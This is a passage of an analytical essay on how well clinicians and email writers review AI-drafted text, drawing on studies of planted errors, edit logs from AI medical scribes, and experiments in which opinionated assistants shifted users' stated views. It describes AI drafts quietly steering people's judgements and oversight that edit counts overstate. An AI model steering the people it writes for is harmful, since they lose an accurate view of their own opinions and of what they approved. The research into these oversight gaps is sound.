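Readers who checked spelling spent more than twice as long as those who skimmed and understood about as little. Clinicians probably don't read drafts just to find typos, because they know they are responsible for the content. But Stanford's clinicians commented more on tone and length than on accuracy, and a clinician who spends 19 seconds making a draft sound less robotic may not notice that it recommends the wrong test.

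Hospitals could get better evidence from the same logs by looking at what clinicians opened as well as how long they took. If a draft mentions a dose and the physician opens the medication list before sending it, the physician has probably checked the dose. If the physician didn't open the list, they either already knew the dose or trusted the draft. Researchers could help separate these cases by comparing how often physicians open the list for their own patients and for a colleague's patients they are covering, whose doses they would rarely know from memory.

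## An experiment with errors planted in the drafts

Edit counts and reading times are indirect evidence of review, because nobody knows what a careful reader should have changed. Researchers who plant an error in a draft know in advance what is wrong with it, so if the reply still contains the error, the reviewer failed to correct it. Such experiments are rare. Of the 16 simulation studies that Hu and colleagues reviewed, most had people judge AI replies as written, and only a few had clinicians edit them.

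### Four faulty drafts out of 18

Biro and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in April 2025 as *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington each saw 18 messages from fictitious patients, with AI drafts. The researchers asked the physicians to review and edit the drafts before "sending" them, a more explicit reminder to check than physicians get in an ordinary inbox.

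Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. They call for different kinds of checking:

| Error in the draft | What a physician needed in order to notice it |
| --- | --- |
| A typo in the name of a medication | Attention to the wording |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | The patient's message and a judgement of its urgency |
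| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug | The parent's message and a different diagnosis |

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood that occurs when the body lacks insulin. Like a stomach virus, it can cause vomiting and stomach pain. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which might have been fine for a child who had one. A physician could not have found this error by reading only the draft, however slowly, because finding it required comparing the advice with the symptoms in the message.

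For each of the four errors, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and one physician corrected all four. That physician may have been unusually careful or just lucky. If every physician had an independent one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a 22 percent chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

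### Edits that left the error in place

For each error, 7 to 9 of the 20 physicians (35 to 45 percent) sent the faulty draft unedited. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, some of those who missed it must have edited something else.

| For each faulty draft, out of 20 physicians | Fewest | Most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent it unedited | 7 | 9 |
| Did not adequately correct the error | 13 | 15 |
| Edited it and still left the error | 4 | 8 |
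| Corrected the error | 5 | 7 |

The third row comes from subtraction. Between 4 (13 − 9) and 8 (15 − 7) physicians edited each draft without fixing what was wrong with it.

The four drafts received 80 reviews in total. Physicians missed the error in about 53 of these and sent the draft unedited in about 32 (the middle of the reported range). They edited the draft in the other 48, correcting the error in about 27 and leaving it in 21. So roughly 44 percent of the edited drafts still contained the error (39 to 48 percent across the reported range).

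An edit rate of 60 percent on these drafts would look like decent oversight on a dashboard. If only close readers edited, as assumed earlier, physicians would have read at least 60 percent of the drafts closely. But if a close reading is one that catches the error, they read only about a third closely. The experiment also gives a rough value for e, the share of drafts not read closely that people still edit. It was 21 out of 53, or about 0.40. At that value, a team that caught no errors would still have an edit rate of 40 percent.

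Physicians could also miss an error after reading the draft. One could have read every word of the vaccination advice without knowing that the guidance had changed. Another might have sensed that the child was seriously ill and added only a line about calling if things got worse, which would hardly be an adequate response to ketoacidosis. The counts measure whether review worked, so the misses may include careful reviews by physicians who lacked the relevant knowledge.

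To tell whether physicians noticed that something was off, researchers also need to know how often they sent the 14 sound drafts unedited. Suppose physicians sent 80 percent of the sound drafts and 40 percent of the faulty ones unedited. Each physician would then send about 11.2 sound drafts and 1.6 faulty ones unedited, so 12.5 percent of the unedited drafts would contain an error, compared with 22 percent of all drafts. If physicians also sent only 40 percent of the sound drafts unedited, 22 percent of the unedited drafts would contain an error, and a physician's decision not to edit a draft would not be evidence of whether it was right.

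### What the physicians thought of the drafts

After the task, 19 of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 18 that they were trustworthy and 15 that they were safe to use. Only one physician had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent at least one message with an error still in it.

Fourteen physicians called the drafts accurate, which is understandable because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But a favourable opinion of the drafts in general does little to help physicians find the bad ones, and may make them harder to find. Biro and colleagues suspect that seeing so many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant, since people tend to become more complacent as automation becomes more reliable.

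A 2026 survey of healthcare professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, fits that explanation. Respondents reported verifying 70 percent of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, and those who had come across errors verified more. The survey can't distinguish complacency from sensible skimming of low-risk passages, but it suggests why trust might survive a high error rate. A physician who misses an error doesn't know they have come across one, so they have no new reason to check.

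### Oncologists who adopted the draft's assessment

A study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston shows how drafts can alter replies even without planted errors. In *The effect of using a large language model*, Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 100 cancer patients, each with a question, and an oncologist edited the cases for realism. Six radiation oncologists first answered messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4's drafts until they considered them acceptable to send. Each worked on 26 cases in both stages, which gave 156 reviews.

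| | Average length |
| --- | --- |
| Replies the oncologists wrote themselves | 34 words |
| GPT-4's drafts | 169 words |
| Drafts after editing | 160 words |

Two other physicians helped sort the content of the replies into ten categories, such as education, advice on managing symptoms at home and instructions to come in urgently. The mix of categories in the edited replies did not differ significantly from the mix in the drafts (p = 0.81), but it did differ significantly from the mix in the oncologists' own replies (p < 0.0001).

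GPT-4's drafts contained more education and contingency plans than the oncologists' own replies. The drafts were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise, or to explain what the clinician would do next. The edited replies resembled the drafts, so the oncologists seem to have often left out instructions they would have given in replies they wrote themselves. The comparison covers only totals, which would not change if an oncologist removed an urgent instruction from one reply and added one to another.

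The oncologists also agreed with each other more after editing drafts. Chen and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two physicians agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.10 for the replies physicians wrote themselves and 0.52 for the edited drafts. If chance agreement were 50 percent, actual agreement would have risen from 55 to 76 percent. Physicians who used the draft only to phrase their own assessments should have kept disagreeing about as much as before. Chen and colleagues conclude that the physicians may have adopted the model's assessment instead.

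A more favourable reading is also possible. An oncologist who types 34 words probably leaves out advice they would gladly give if it took no effort. Mass General Brigham, the health system that includes the hospital, suggests in its account of the study that physicians kept the educational passages because they valued them. That would explain much of the added length and perhaps some of the added agreement, but not why a physician would drop an instruction to come in.

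The oncologists did not know whether a person or GPT-4 had written the drafts, and in 31 percent of cases they believed that a person had. In those cases, deference to a machine can't explain why they kept what they did. The draft probably influenced them simply by being there, as a default option does.

The oncologists judged 58 percent of the drafts acceptable to send without further editing. They also thought that 11 of the 156 reviews involved a risk of severe harm and one a risk of death, mostly because the draft misjudged how urgent the problem was. But the oncologists whose vigilance was in question also rated the danger, so a draft would count as safe if its reviewer overlooked a sign of an emergency. Biro and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the errors themselves.

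### Disagreeing with a draft and sending it anyway

In the summer of 2025, nine eye surgeons at Sankara Eye Hospital in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery for the study *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025). Each question got three answers from different doctors: one written from scratch, one based on an AI draft the doctor could edit directly, and one based on an AI draft the doctor could change only by instructing the AI. When they could edit directly, the doctors changed 34 of the 144 drafts and left the other 110 unchanged.

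The times suggest that many of those 110 had a reader. Doctors spent 27.9 seconds per answer on average, and 50.2 seconds on the answers they edited, so the unedited ones took about

(144 × 27.9 − 34 × 50.2) / 110 ≈ 21 seconds

each. The unedited drafts averaged about 357 characters, or some 60 words, which an adult reads in about 15 seconds. Individual times varied widely, so some drafts may still have gone out unread.

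One surgeon described reading a draft that told patients to wait a week before washing their hair in the shower or bath. He would have said two weeks, but he left the draft unchanged because it was "not completely wrong", and he corrected drafts only when he disagreed strongly. If researchers had planted "one week" as an error, they would have recorded a miss even though he had noticed it.

Only about a fifth of the surgeons' edits corrected wrong or ambiguous content, which is the kind of edit a planted error is meant to provoke. Across both kinds of editing, Sharma and colleagues counted 27 such corrections, 63 deletions of redundant detail, 43 additions and 9 changes of wording. Some of the corrections mattered. For example, when a draft assured patients that no needle would go into the eye during surgery, one surgeon rewrote the sentence and another told the AI to remove it.

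Giving the AI instructions also created new mistakes. A surgeon asked it to remove the third sentence, and it removed the second. The software highlighted every change, which helped doctors notice such mistakes, but an instruction to fix an error does not guarantee that the error is gone.

The lightly edited answers were no worse than those the doctors wrote from scratch. Other surgeons at the hospital rated all the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. They judged 14 of the 144 answers written from scratch to be harmful, compared with 7 of those produced by editing a draft directly and 5 of those produced by giving instructions to change it. Many of the answers written from scratch were very short, and a hurried sentence such as "You can resume your daily activities" can leave out a necessary precaution. The raters may also have given fluent answers too much credit,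 as Biro's physicians seem to have done.

### Errors that physicians caught

Reviewers catch some errors more often than Biro's results suggest. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI-drafted notes summarising patients' emergency visits. One draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the physicians removed the claim, and the least experienced left it in. This was a single error, but a false statement about a procedure is probably much easier to spot than a diagnosis missing from the draft.

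An audit of 50 drafts in that study also found six with something missing. Of the 36 notes that the same physicians had written for those cases without AI, 21 left out the same item. Without that comparison, the omissions would have looked like a fault of the AI. Biro's 18 messages all came with a draft, so the experiment can't show how many of the 15 physicians who missed the ketoacidosis would also have missed it when writing from scratch.

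Clinicians can also stop an error by not using the draft. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) at Stanford used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 real drafts by comparing each one with earlier replies to similar messages.

| | Drafts | Errors found | Errors per draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Used | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
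| Not used | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

The drafts that clinicians used had far fewer obvious faults than the drafts they didn't use, such as an incomplete answer, a wrong name in the greeting or details from another patient's record. This could mean clinicians read the drafts and rejected the bad ones. But simple questions may lead to both better drafts and more use of them, which would produce the same pattern even if clinicians didn't read much.

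Some subtle errors were slightly more common in the used drafts. The largest increase, 1.1 percentage points, was in failures to refer an urgent problem to someone who could deal with it. This fits the researchers' expectation that clinicians screen out surface flaws and miss gaps in clinical reasoning, but the evidence is very weak. In 132 drafts, 1.1 percentage points is one or two messages. The error checker was also unreliable, matching a physician's exact labels in only 50 of 100 drafts. Finally, the comparison covers errors in the drafts, not in the replies patients received, and clinicians may have corrected some of the 36 before sending.

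If clinicians reject the obviously bad drafts, the errors left for the editing stage will be harder to catch. A catch rate measured on a random mix of errors would then overstate how often clinicians catch errors in the drafts they choose to use.

### From a simulation to an inbox

Nobody seems to have repeated Biro's experiment on patient messages with a larger group of physicians. The figures are imprecise because only 20 took part. If they were a random sample of primary care physicians, 15 misses out of 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate from about 53 to 89 percent. Four errors are also a very small sample of the ways a draft can go wrong, and adding physicians would not help with that.

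The physicians edited less than clinicians do in practice. They sent 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts unchanged, whereas UW Health's physicians left every character unchanged in only 1.4 percent of the drafts they used. Part of that gap may be due to signatures and personal greetings, which physicians have little reason to add for a fictitious patient. They also can't remember a fictitious patient's last visit or look through years of records. With a real child, a known family history of diabetes might have prompted the right question. Physicians also have a much stronger reason to be careful with real patients, but less time when their inbox is full. These differences are hard to weigh against each other, so the miss rate in a clinic could be higher or lower.

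The rate of dangerous drafts in the experiment was not far from what GPT-4 produced in 2023. Four of the 18 drafts, or 22 percent, had planted errors, but only two, or 11 percent, involved emergencies (the possible blood clot and the ketoacidosis). The Boston oncologists saw a risk of severe harm or death in nearly 8 percent of their reviews of GPT-4's drafts. Newer models probably make such mistakes less often.

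Better drafts could make review worse and still make patients safer. Let p be the share of drafts with a serious error and c the share of those errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers add no errors of their own, the share of replies that reach patients with a serious error is

p(1 − c)

If 8 percent of drafts contain a serious error (p = 0.08) and reviewers catch a third of those errors (c = 1/3), about 5.3 percent of replies would still contain one when sent. If a better model cut p to 0.02 and reviewers relaxed so much that c fell to 0.10, the figure would be 1.8 percent. Patients would be better off, even though reviewers would miss nine errors in ten instead of two in three. Whether either rate is acceptable depends on how often physicians make serious errors when they write without a draft.

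A hospital could measure c in its own inbox by planting errors in a few real drafts. It would have to hold any reply based on those drafts until someone had confirmed that the error was gone. Staff would need to know in general that such tests take place, which might make them more careful. The hospital would also need some untouched drafts to see whether staff change faulty drafts more often than sound ones.

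The same test could show which changes to the software improve review. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested questions that users had to answer before they could accept AI output. The 214 participants did non-medical writing tasks for which the AI proposed a plan and a draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. But participants found it more helpful to be asked how the result would change if a key step were different. Asking both kinds of question worked no better and may have been worse. Hospitals could therefore pick the wrong safeguards if they choose them by asking clinicians which ones they find useful.

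## Experiments on writing email with AI suggestions

Software can also slow people down by offering AI text in smaller pieces, so the writer has to decide about each one. Two email experiments compared people who built a reply from suggested sentences with people who received a whole draft.

### Letters to a legislator's office

In *Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication*, Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) asked 120 Americans with an interest in politics to play staff members in a legislator's office. Each answered three letters about subjects such as health insurance, climate change and Covid relief. The letters averaged 97 words and came from Resistbot, a service people use to write to their elected officials.

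The researchers randomly assigned 40 people to each of three conditions. The first group wrote without help. The second could type "@" to open a menu of five GPT-3 sentences that either continued their text or answered a sentence they had highlighted in the letter. The third could click "Generate" to put a whole draft in the editor.

| | No AI | Suggested sentences | Whole draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
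| Minutes for all three letters | 16.4 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| Words per reply | 116 | 91 | 88 |
| Share of the text that participants wrote | 100% | 49% | 24% |
| Readers' rating of the reply (0 to 1) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

People given whole drafts finished in about half the time and were more satisfied with the help. People given suggested sentences saved almost no time, but they contributed about twice as much of the text and felt more strongly that they had written the emails themselves. Their replies repeated pairs of words slightly more often than those of the other two groups, so contributing more of the text did not make their wording more varied.

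The group given whole drafts sent 31 of its 120 replies (26 percent) unchanged and discarded the draft completely for only two. The drafts averaged 74 words. If 76 percent of an 88-word reply came from the draft, participants typically kept about 67 of the draft's words and added 21 of their own, so most of their editing was adding text.

The additions probably helped. A separate group of readers rated how helpful and reasonable the replies were, giving GPT-3's unedited drafts 0.62 and the versions participants worked on 0.69. But neither group could judge whether a reply was accurate about the legislator. A real staff member would have to check a sentence like "I support this bill" against the legislator's position, and these participants had nothing to check it against.

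### Replying to one sentence at a time

In *Content-Driven Local Response*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) designed a phone app that lets people answer an email while reading it. Tapping a sentence in the email opens a small box with two positive, two neutral and two negative suggested answers, shown two at a time. The user can pick one, type a few words to get better suggestions, or write their own answer. A second screen joins the answers into an email, and an "Improve" button has the AI rewrite the whole text.

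In a preliminary study, 17 people from the researchers' university network used an early version of the app to answer two simulated emails a day for five days. They typed no guidance for nearly 80 percent of the suggestions they accepted, and 30 percent of their emails consisted of suggestions they didn't edit afterward. That 30 percent is about 50 emails at most. The incoming emails were long, with a median of 227 words, and people accepted about nine suggestions per reply.

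In the main experiment, 126 people each answered nine emails on their own phones. They used the sentence-by-sentence design for three, a whole-draft generator for three and no AI for three. For each email, they received a briefing with facts to include, such as a date when they were unavailable for a school reunion. The AI was not given the briefing, so in most cases a reply could include these facts only if the participant supplied them or picked a suggestion that happened to fit.

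| | No AI | Sentence by sentence | Whole draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes per email | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Emails missing a key fact | 13% | 23% | 18% |

Participants sent 78 percent of the whole drafts without editing them, three times the rate in the legislator experiment. One likely reason is that in 82 percent of cases they had typed an instruction before generating the draft. Somebody who types "can't make the 14th, suggest the 21st" has already decided what the email should say and may have nothing to change. Typing is also slower on a phone, which makes editing less worthwhile.

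At least 77 percent of the unedited drafts contained the key facts, even if every incomplete email was unedited. An edit count alone would not have shown whether the senders had contributed anything.

Much of the increase in emails missing key facts came from a small number that the AI wrote without any guidance from participants. Across the two AI designs, participants generated 83 full replies without first typing an instruction or answering any sentence, and 49 percent of those lacked a key fact. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 17 percent of the other AI-assisted emails missing a fact, not far above the 13 percent for emails that people typed themselves.

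### Decisions that leave no edits

Suppose a colleague's email asks whether you can present on Tuesday, whether $200 is enough for lunch and whether to invite the sales team. You select "Yes, Tuesday works", choose a suggestion that asks for more money over two that accept the budget, and leave the third question unanswered. You made three decisions about what to say, but the edit distance between the suggestions you chose and the text you sent is zero.

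The number of possible replies grows quickly with such choices. If a person answers n sentences and picks one of k suggestions each time, they can produce

kⁿ

different emails without editing a word. With six suggestions and nine answers, as in the preliminary study, that is about 10 million. A person who presses "Generate" once gets a single text to keep, change or throw away. An unchanged email that someone assembled from sentences can therefore reveal much more about what they wanted to say, provided that they compared the suggestions before choosing.

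There is some evidence that people do compare the suggestions. In Fu and colleagues' legislator experiment, participants opened 6.6 menus per letter and used 3.3 suggestions, so they took nothing from half the menus and used a tenth of the sentences offered. They accepted a suggestion from 61 percent of the menus they opened by highlighting part of the letter, but from only 37 percent of the others, where the suggestions were generated with less context.

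Participants spent about 77 seconds per letter choosing suggestions, or 12 seconds per menu. An average reader can read about 46 words in 12 seconds, while five suggestions could contain about 75. Participants probably read some sentences and skimmed the rest. Some suggestions were also too similar for the choice to mean much, and one participant complained that most began with "I agree!"

In the phone experiment, a third of accepted suggestions came from the second or third page of the menu, which participants could reach only by paging past at least two other suggestions. The other two-thirds are as hard to interpret as taps on the first of Smart Reply's three suggestions. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) warns that people can accept suggestions too quickly to think about them.

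Even choosing suggestions carefully is a poor way to catch omissions. A person can pick a true and suitable answer to every sentence in an email and still forget to mention that they will be away. This may be why the sentence-by-sentence design produced more incomplete emails than whole drafts did. The difference remained when Zindulka and colleagues accounted for which replies people had generated without any input. They propose that people may be tempted to finish quickly when suggestions load automatically.

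However, the experiment is an imperfect test of choosing suggested sentences. In roughly a third of the emails, participants skipped the sentence suggestions and went straight to the second screen. They accepted an AI rewrite of the whole text in 72 percent of emails, and sent the last such rewrite unchanged 84 percent of the time. Even someone who had chosen every sentence carefully would have had to reread the email to know that the rewrite kept its meaning.

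Companies that want to measure review could record which suggestions a person passed over. This record can be better evidence of a decision than a changed character in the text, but it doesn't show that the person read the final email.

### Accepting what isn't wrong

Choosing a suggested sentence also doesn't show that the writer would have said the same thing without the suggestion. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after they had written a short post about the effects of social media on society. Whenever the writers paused, an AI assistant set by the researchers to favour one side had suggested how to continue. The interviewers replayed each session and asked what the person had been thinking at particular moments.

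Many participants had used a low standard, keeping a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it. One accepted sentences because they "didn't contradict what I was going to say". Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted one criticism after another because "they weren't wrong". The eye surgeon who left a draft alone because it was "not completely wrong" seems to have used a similar standard.

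Two interviewees said that after several good suggestions they began pressing the tab key before reaching the end of the sentence. Interviewees generally still felt in control, because they could always delete or change the text later. Three found the assistant a constant intrusion, and one of them typed fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

A much larger study comes closer than an interview can to showing how often people settle for text that is merely not wrong, because its participants recorded their views before they saw any AI text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults respond to three political proposals each. Participants rated their agreement with each proposal from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. An AI model then wrote another paragraph from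 one of those three inputs, and the researchers asked the participant to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

Participants edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, and usually very lightly. The edit rate stayed below 30 percent even when the model was given only the rating and had to generate the reasons itself. Some of its reasons would have matched the participant's by chance, since people tend to give the same few arguments about a familiar policy, but it is hard to believe that they matched in more than 70 percent of cases.

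Participants preferred the AI text to their own paragraph 63 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they weren't choosing the AI text just to save effort.

Other people then read both kinds of paragraph without knowing how each was written. In the cases where writers did not prefer their own version, readers rated the AI-assisted writers' opinions as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme and the writers as 7.8 points more confident. Most writers had said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. In a follow-up study, warning writers about such effects did not noticeably change how often they edited.

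A shift of 4.5 points is small enough for a careful writer to miss, so it does not prove that people failed to read the text. It shows that people can sincerely believe a text says what they think and still be slightly wrong about how it will come across. The paragraphs also had no particular recipient, and people may edit more when a colleague will hold them to what they wrote.

### Suggestions that change the writer's opinion

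In an earlier experiment, AI suggestions seem to have changed what people said they believed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third to a GPT-3 assistant that argued it was good, a third to one that argued it was bad and a third to no assistant. When a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept one word at a time.

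People whose assistant favoured or criticised social media were about twice as likely to argue the assistant's position as people who wrote alone. In a separate survey afterwards, 45 percent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount.

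Let a₀ be the share of people who express a view after writing alone, and a₁ the share who express it after writing with suggestions that favour it. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the share of the second group's supporters who would not have expressed that view without the suggestions is at least

(a₁ − a₀) / a₁

With a₀ = 0.35 and a₁ = 0.45, 22 percent of the people who agreed with the favourable assistant afterwards would not have given that answer if they had written alone. The true share could be higher, because people who reacted against the assistant may have cancelled out some of those it persuaded.

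Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions beforehand, because people might have stuck to an answer they had already given. As a result, they can't tell which individuals changed their minds, but random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair. The survey came soon after the writing, so the effect may not have lasted.

Accepting suggestions without thought explains only part of the shift in the opinions expressed in the posts. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves and took only 11.5 percent entirely from the assistant. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistants shifted the opinion in the posts by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. The slower writers' posts may have shifted less because these writers held firmer opinions. Among participants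 whose own view the assistant opposed, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

These posts would count as mostly human work under a measure of edits. But Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 of the same writing sessions and found that the assistant also influenced the words people typed themselves. People who saw a suggestion about a topic, such as loneliness, had 1.65 times the odds of writing about that topic in their own words. Part of this association could arise because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun. The random assignment provides better evidence, because people given the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to harms such as addiction and bullying than people who wrote alone.

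This makes agreement after the fact hard to interpret. Suppose a manager asks an employee whether a project should go ahead. The employee has no firm opinion, and the draft reply recommends a delay for two plausible reasons. She reads it, finds the reasons convincing and sends it unchanged. If asked, she would truthfully say the email expresses her view, but she didn't hold that view before she opened the draft. If five employees use the same software and all recommend a delay, the manager may have received something closer to one opinion than five.

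The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided and chose a subject because few people have entrenched views about it. Ordinary email software may influence writers less, and persuasion can't change facts such as a meeting date. The problem is most relevant to emails that give advice or an assessment.

### Forming a view while editing

One reply is that people often find out what they think by reading and editing. If the employee had changed her mind after reading a colleague's memo, we would still say the email expressed her view. And if a text had to match its writer's earlier opinion to count as endorsed, much ordinary writing would fail the test, because people revise their arguments as they write.

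Some of the interviews support this. One person accepted the sentence "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, and then explained the claim from personal experience. Others wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disagreed with. In *PersonaMail* (2026), a test of an email tool with 16 people, some participants said the tool prompted them to think more fully about what they wanted to say.

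I think the reply is right that endorsement doesn't require a prior view. The employee endorses her email if she has weighed the reasons for a delay and would have rejected bad ones. But someone who would have been just as content with a draft recommending the opposite has judged very little, even if they read every word.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test for tone in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. In the study, 175 full-time employees in Japan and the United States each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss, such as a late request for leave. They wrote the first email alone and could start each of the other two from a draft. One draft was fairly direct, and the other was full of apologies, including one for "this selfish request". Before sending each email, participants saw a prompt to confirm that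 they wanted to send it to their boss.

| Share of the sent email that came from the draft | Direct draft | Apologetic draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American participants | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Japanese participants | 86.9% | 90.4% |

The Americans kept almost the same share of both drafts, although the apologetic one was very different from their own writing. Their emails based on it had about five more polite or indirect expressions per 100 words than the emails they wrote alone. The Japanese participants, whose own emails were more deferential, kept slightly less of the direct draft. This suggests some resistance to a tone that might offend a superior, but they still kept most of that draft.

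The tone of these emails depended mainly on which draft the software supplied, much as suggested replies had set the tone in Hohenstein and colleagues' chats. People may consider either tone acceptable, especially when the boss is imaginary, and they might treat opposite recommendations very differently. The sample also leaves out many of the people most likely to object, because Sakai and colleagues analysed only those who had asked for both drafts, and 36 percent of the Americans had not. Some of the Americans who used neither draft said they wanted to write what they really felt.

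## Clinical notes with no recorded edits

Doctors write notes of medical visits for the patient's file, and most of the readers are other clinicians rather than patients. Many doctors now use an *AI medical scribe*, a program that listens to the visit and drafts a note that the doctor can edit before adding it to the record. Researchers find a missing edit as hard to interpret in these drafts as in patient messages.

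A visit note is in one respect easier to check than a draft reply, because the doctor was in the room and can compare the text with what they remember. But Coiera and Fraile-Navarro (2026), in *AI Scribes*, point out that clinicians also sort out what matters and test their ideas about a case by writing the note. A doctor who only reviews a finished note may do less of that thinking, even if they find nothing to change.

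### What happened to 138,196 notes in Sweden

Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, studied clinics and hospitals that the health company Capio runs in Sweden. Between April 2024 and October 2025, clinicians there generated 376,596 notes with a scribe made by Tandem Health. The number in the title is what remained after two exclusions:

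| | Notes |
| --- | --- |
| Generated | 376,596 |
| Excluded: no recorded edits | 138,196 |
| Excluded: more than three hours between first and last edit | 2,247 |
| Analysed | 236,153 |

Every note counted in the title therefore has a recorded edit, and the 138,196 come on top of that number. They make up 36.7 percent of all notes generated. (The paper also puts this share at about 42 percent, which doesn't match its own totals.)

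Conversations with users suggested that notes without edits had met at least three different fates. The table shows which records would tell them apart.

| What the clinician did | Edit recorded in the scribe | Note transferred to the patient's record | Final record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the draft as generated | No | Yes | Same as the draft |
| Transferred the draft and changed it in the record system | No | Yes | Different from the draft |
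| Abandoned the draft and wrote a new note | No | No | Different from the draft |

The scribe logged transfers, and managers at each site could monitor them, but the data extracted for the study did not include the transfer log. The researchers could have used that log to identify the abandoned drafts, but they would also have needed the final notes from the record system to separate the other two groups. Without these data, the share of generated notes that entered the record unchanged could be anywhere from zero to 36.7 percent.

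Some of the 138,196 excluded notes may have been edited. Sanmark and colleagues measured editing time from the first recorded input to the last, and in their abstract they describe the excluded notes as having an editing time of zero. If a doctor made a single change, the first input was also the last, so the time could be zero. The paper doesn't make clear whether the excluded notes include any like this.

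Leaving these notes out raised the median editing time considerably. Among edited notes, the median was about 84 seconds both in clinicians' first two months with the scribe and afterwards. When the researchers counted notes without edits as taking zero seconds, the medians fell to 20 and 22 seconds. Some of the researchers have ties to Tandem Health, but academic coauthors set the exclusion in advance, and it made the product look slower to use.

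Editing time is also a poor measure of reading. A doctor who reads a draft for two minutes and then corrects a dose in three seconds has an editing time of three seconds at most. Editing took about twice as long on mobile devices as on desktop computers, probably because typing on a touch screen is slow.

The share of notes without edits barely changed with experience, from 42.4 percent in the first two months to 41.2 percent later. Clinicians may still have become less vigilant, because notes without edits can include both abandoned drafts and drafts accepted unchanged. For example, if clinicians at first abandoned 12 of every 100 drafts and accepted 30 unchanged, then later abandoned 2 and accepted 39 unchanged, the share without edits would fall from 42 to 41 percent while unchanged acceptance rose by almost a third. The scribe requires a review period before a clinician can transfer a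 note, but this doesn't ensure that the clinician reads it.

### One unedited note in seven at UC Davis

Thirty-one physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how much of the text they changed. Because of technical problems, the scribe's vendor could supply this measure for only 960 individual notes, or 12.7 percent. Physicians left 143 of the 960 unedited (14.9 percent), and the median share of words changed was 9.0 percent.

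The unedited share of all 7,545 notes would be 1.9 percent if the physicians had edited every unmeasured note, and 89 percent if they had edited none of them. Neither extreme is believable. A technical fault probably had little to do with how carefully anyone edited, but it may well have affected some physicians' notes more than others'. The measured notes include none from dermatology, endocrinology, or obstetrics and gynecology, and 97 percent came from family practice and internal medicine. Individual physicians generated between 10 and 809 notes in the pilot, so the 14.9 percent could largely reflect the habits of a few physicians who generated many notes.

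Unlike most edit logs, the pilot also includes a separate estimate of how many drafts needed correcting. Physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits for omissions, invented facts, misplaced information and bias. They found omissions in 18 percent and invented facts in 11.5 percent. In 19 drafts (5.3 percent), they found an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. But 68 percent of the drafts had no error that posed more than a negligible risk.

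Physicians edited 85 percent of the measured notes, but only 32 percent of the rated drafts had an error scored above zero on the harm scale. If the rated drafts were typical, physicians edited at least half of the notes for reasons other than such errors, and a careful physician could have left far more than 15 percent unedited.

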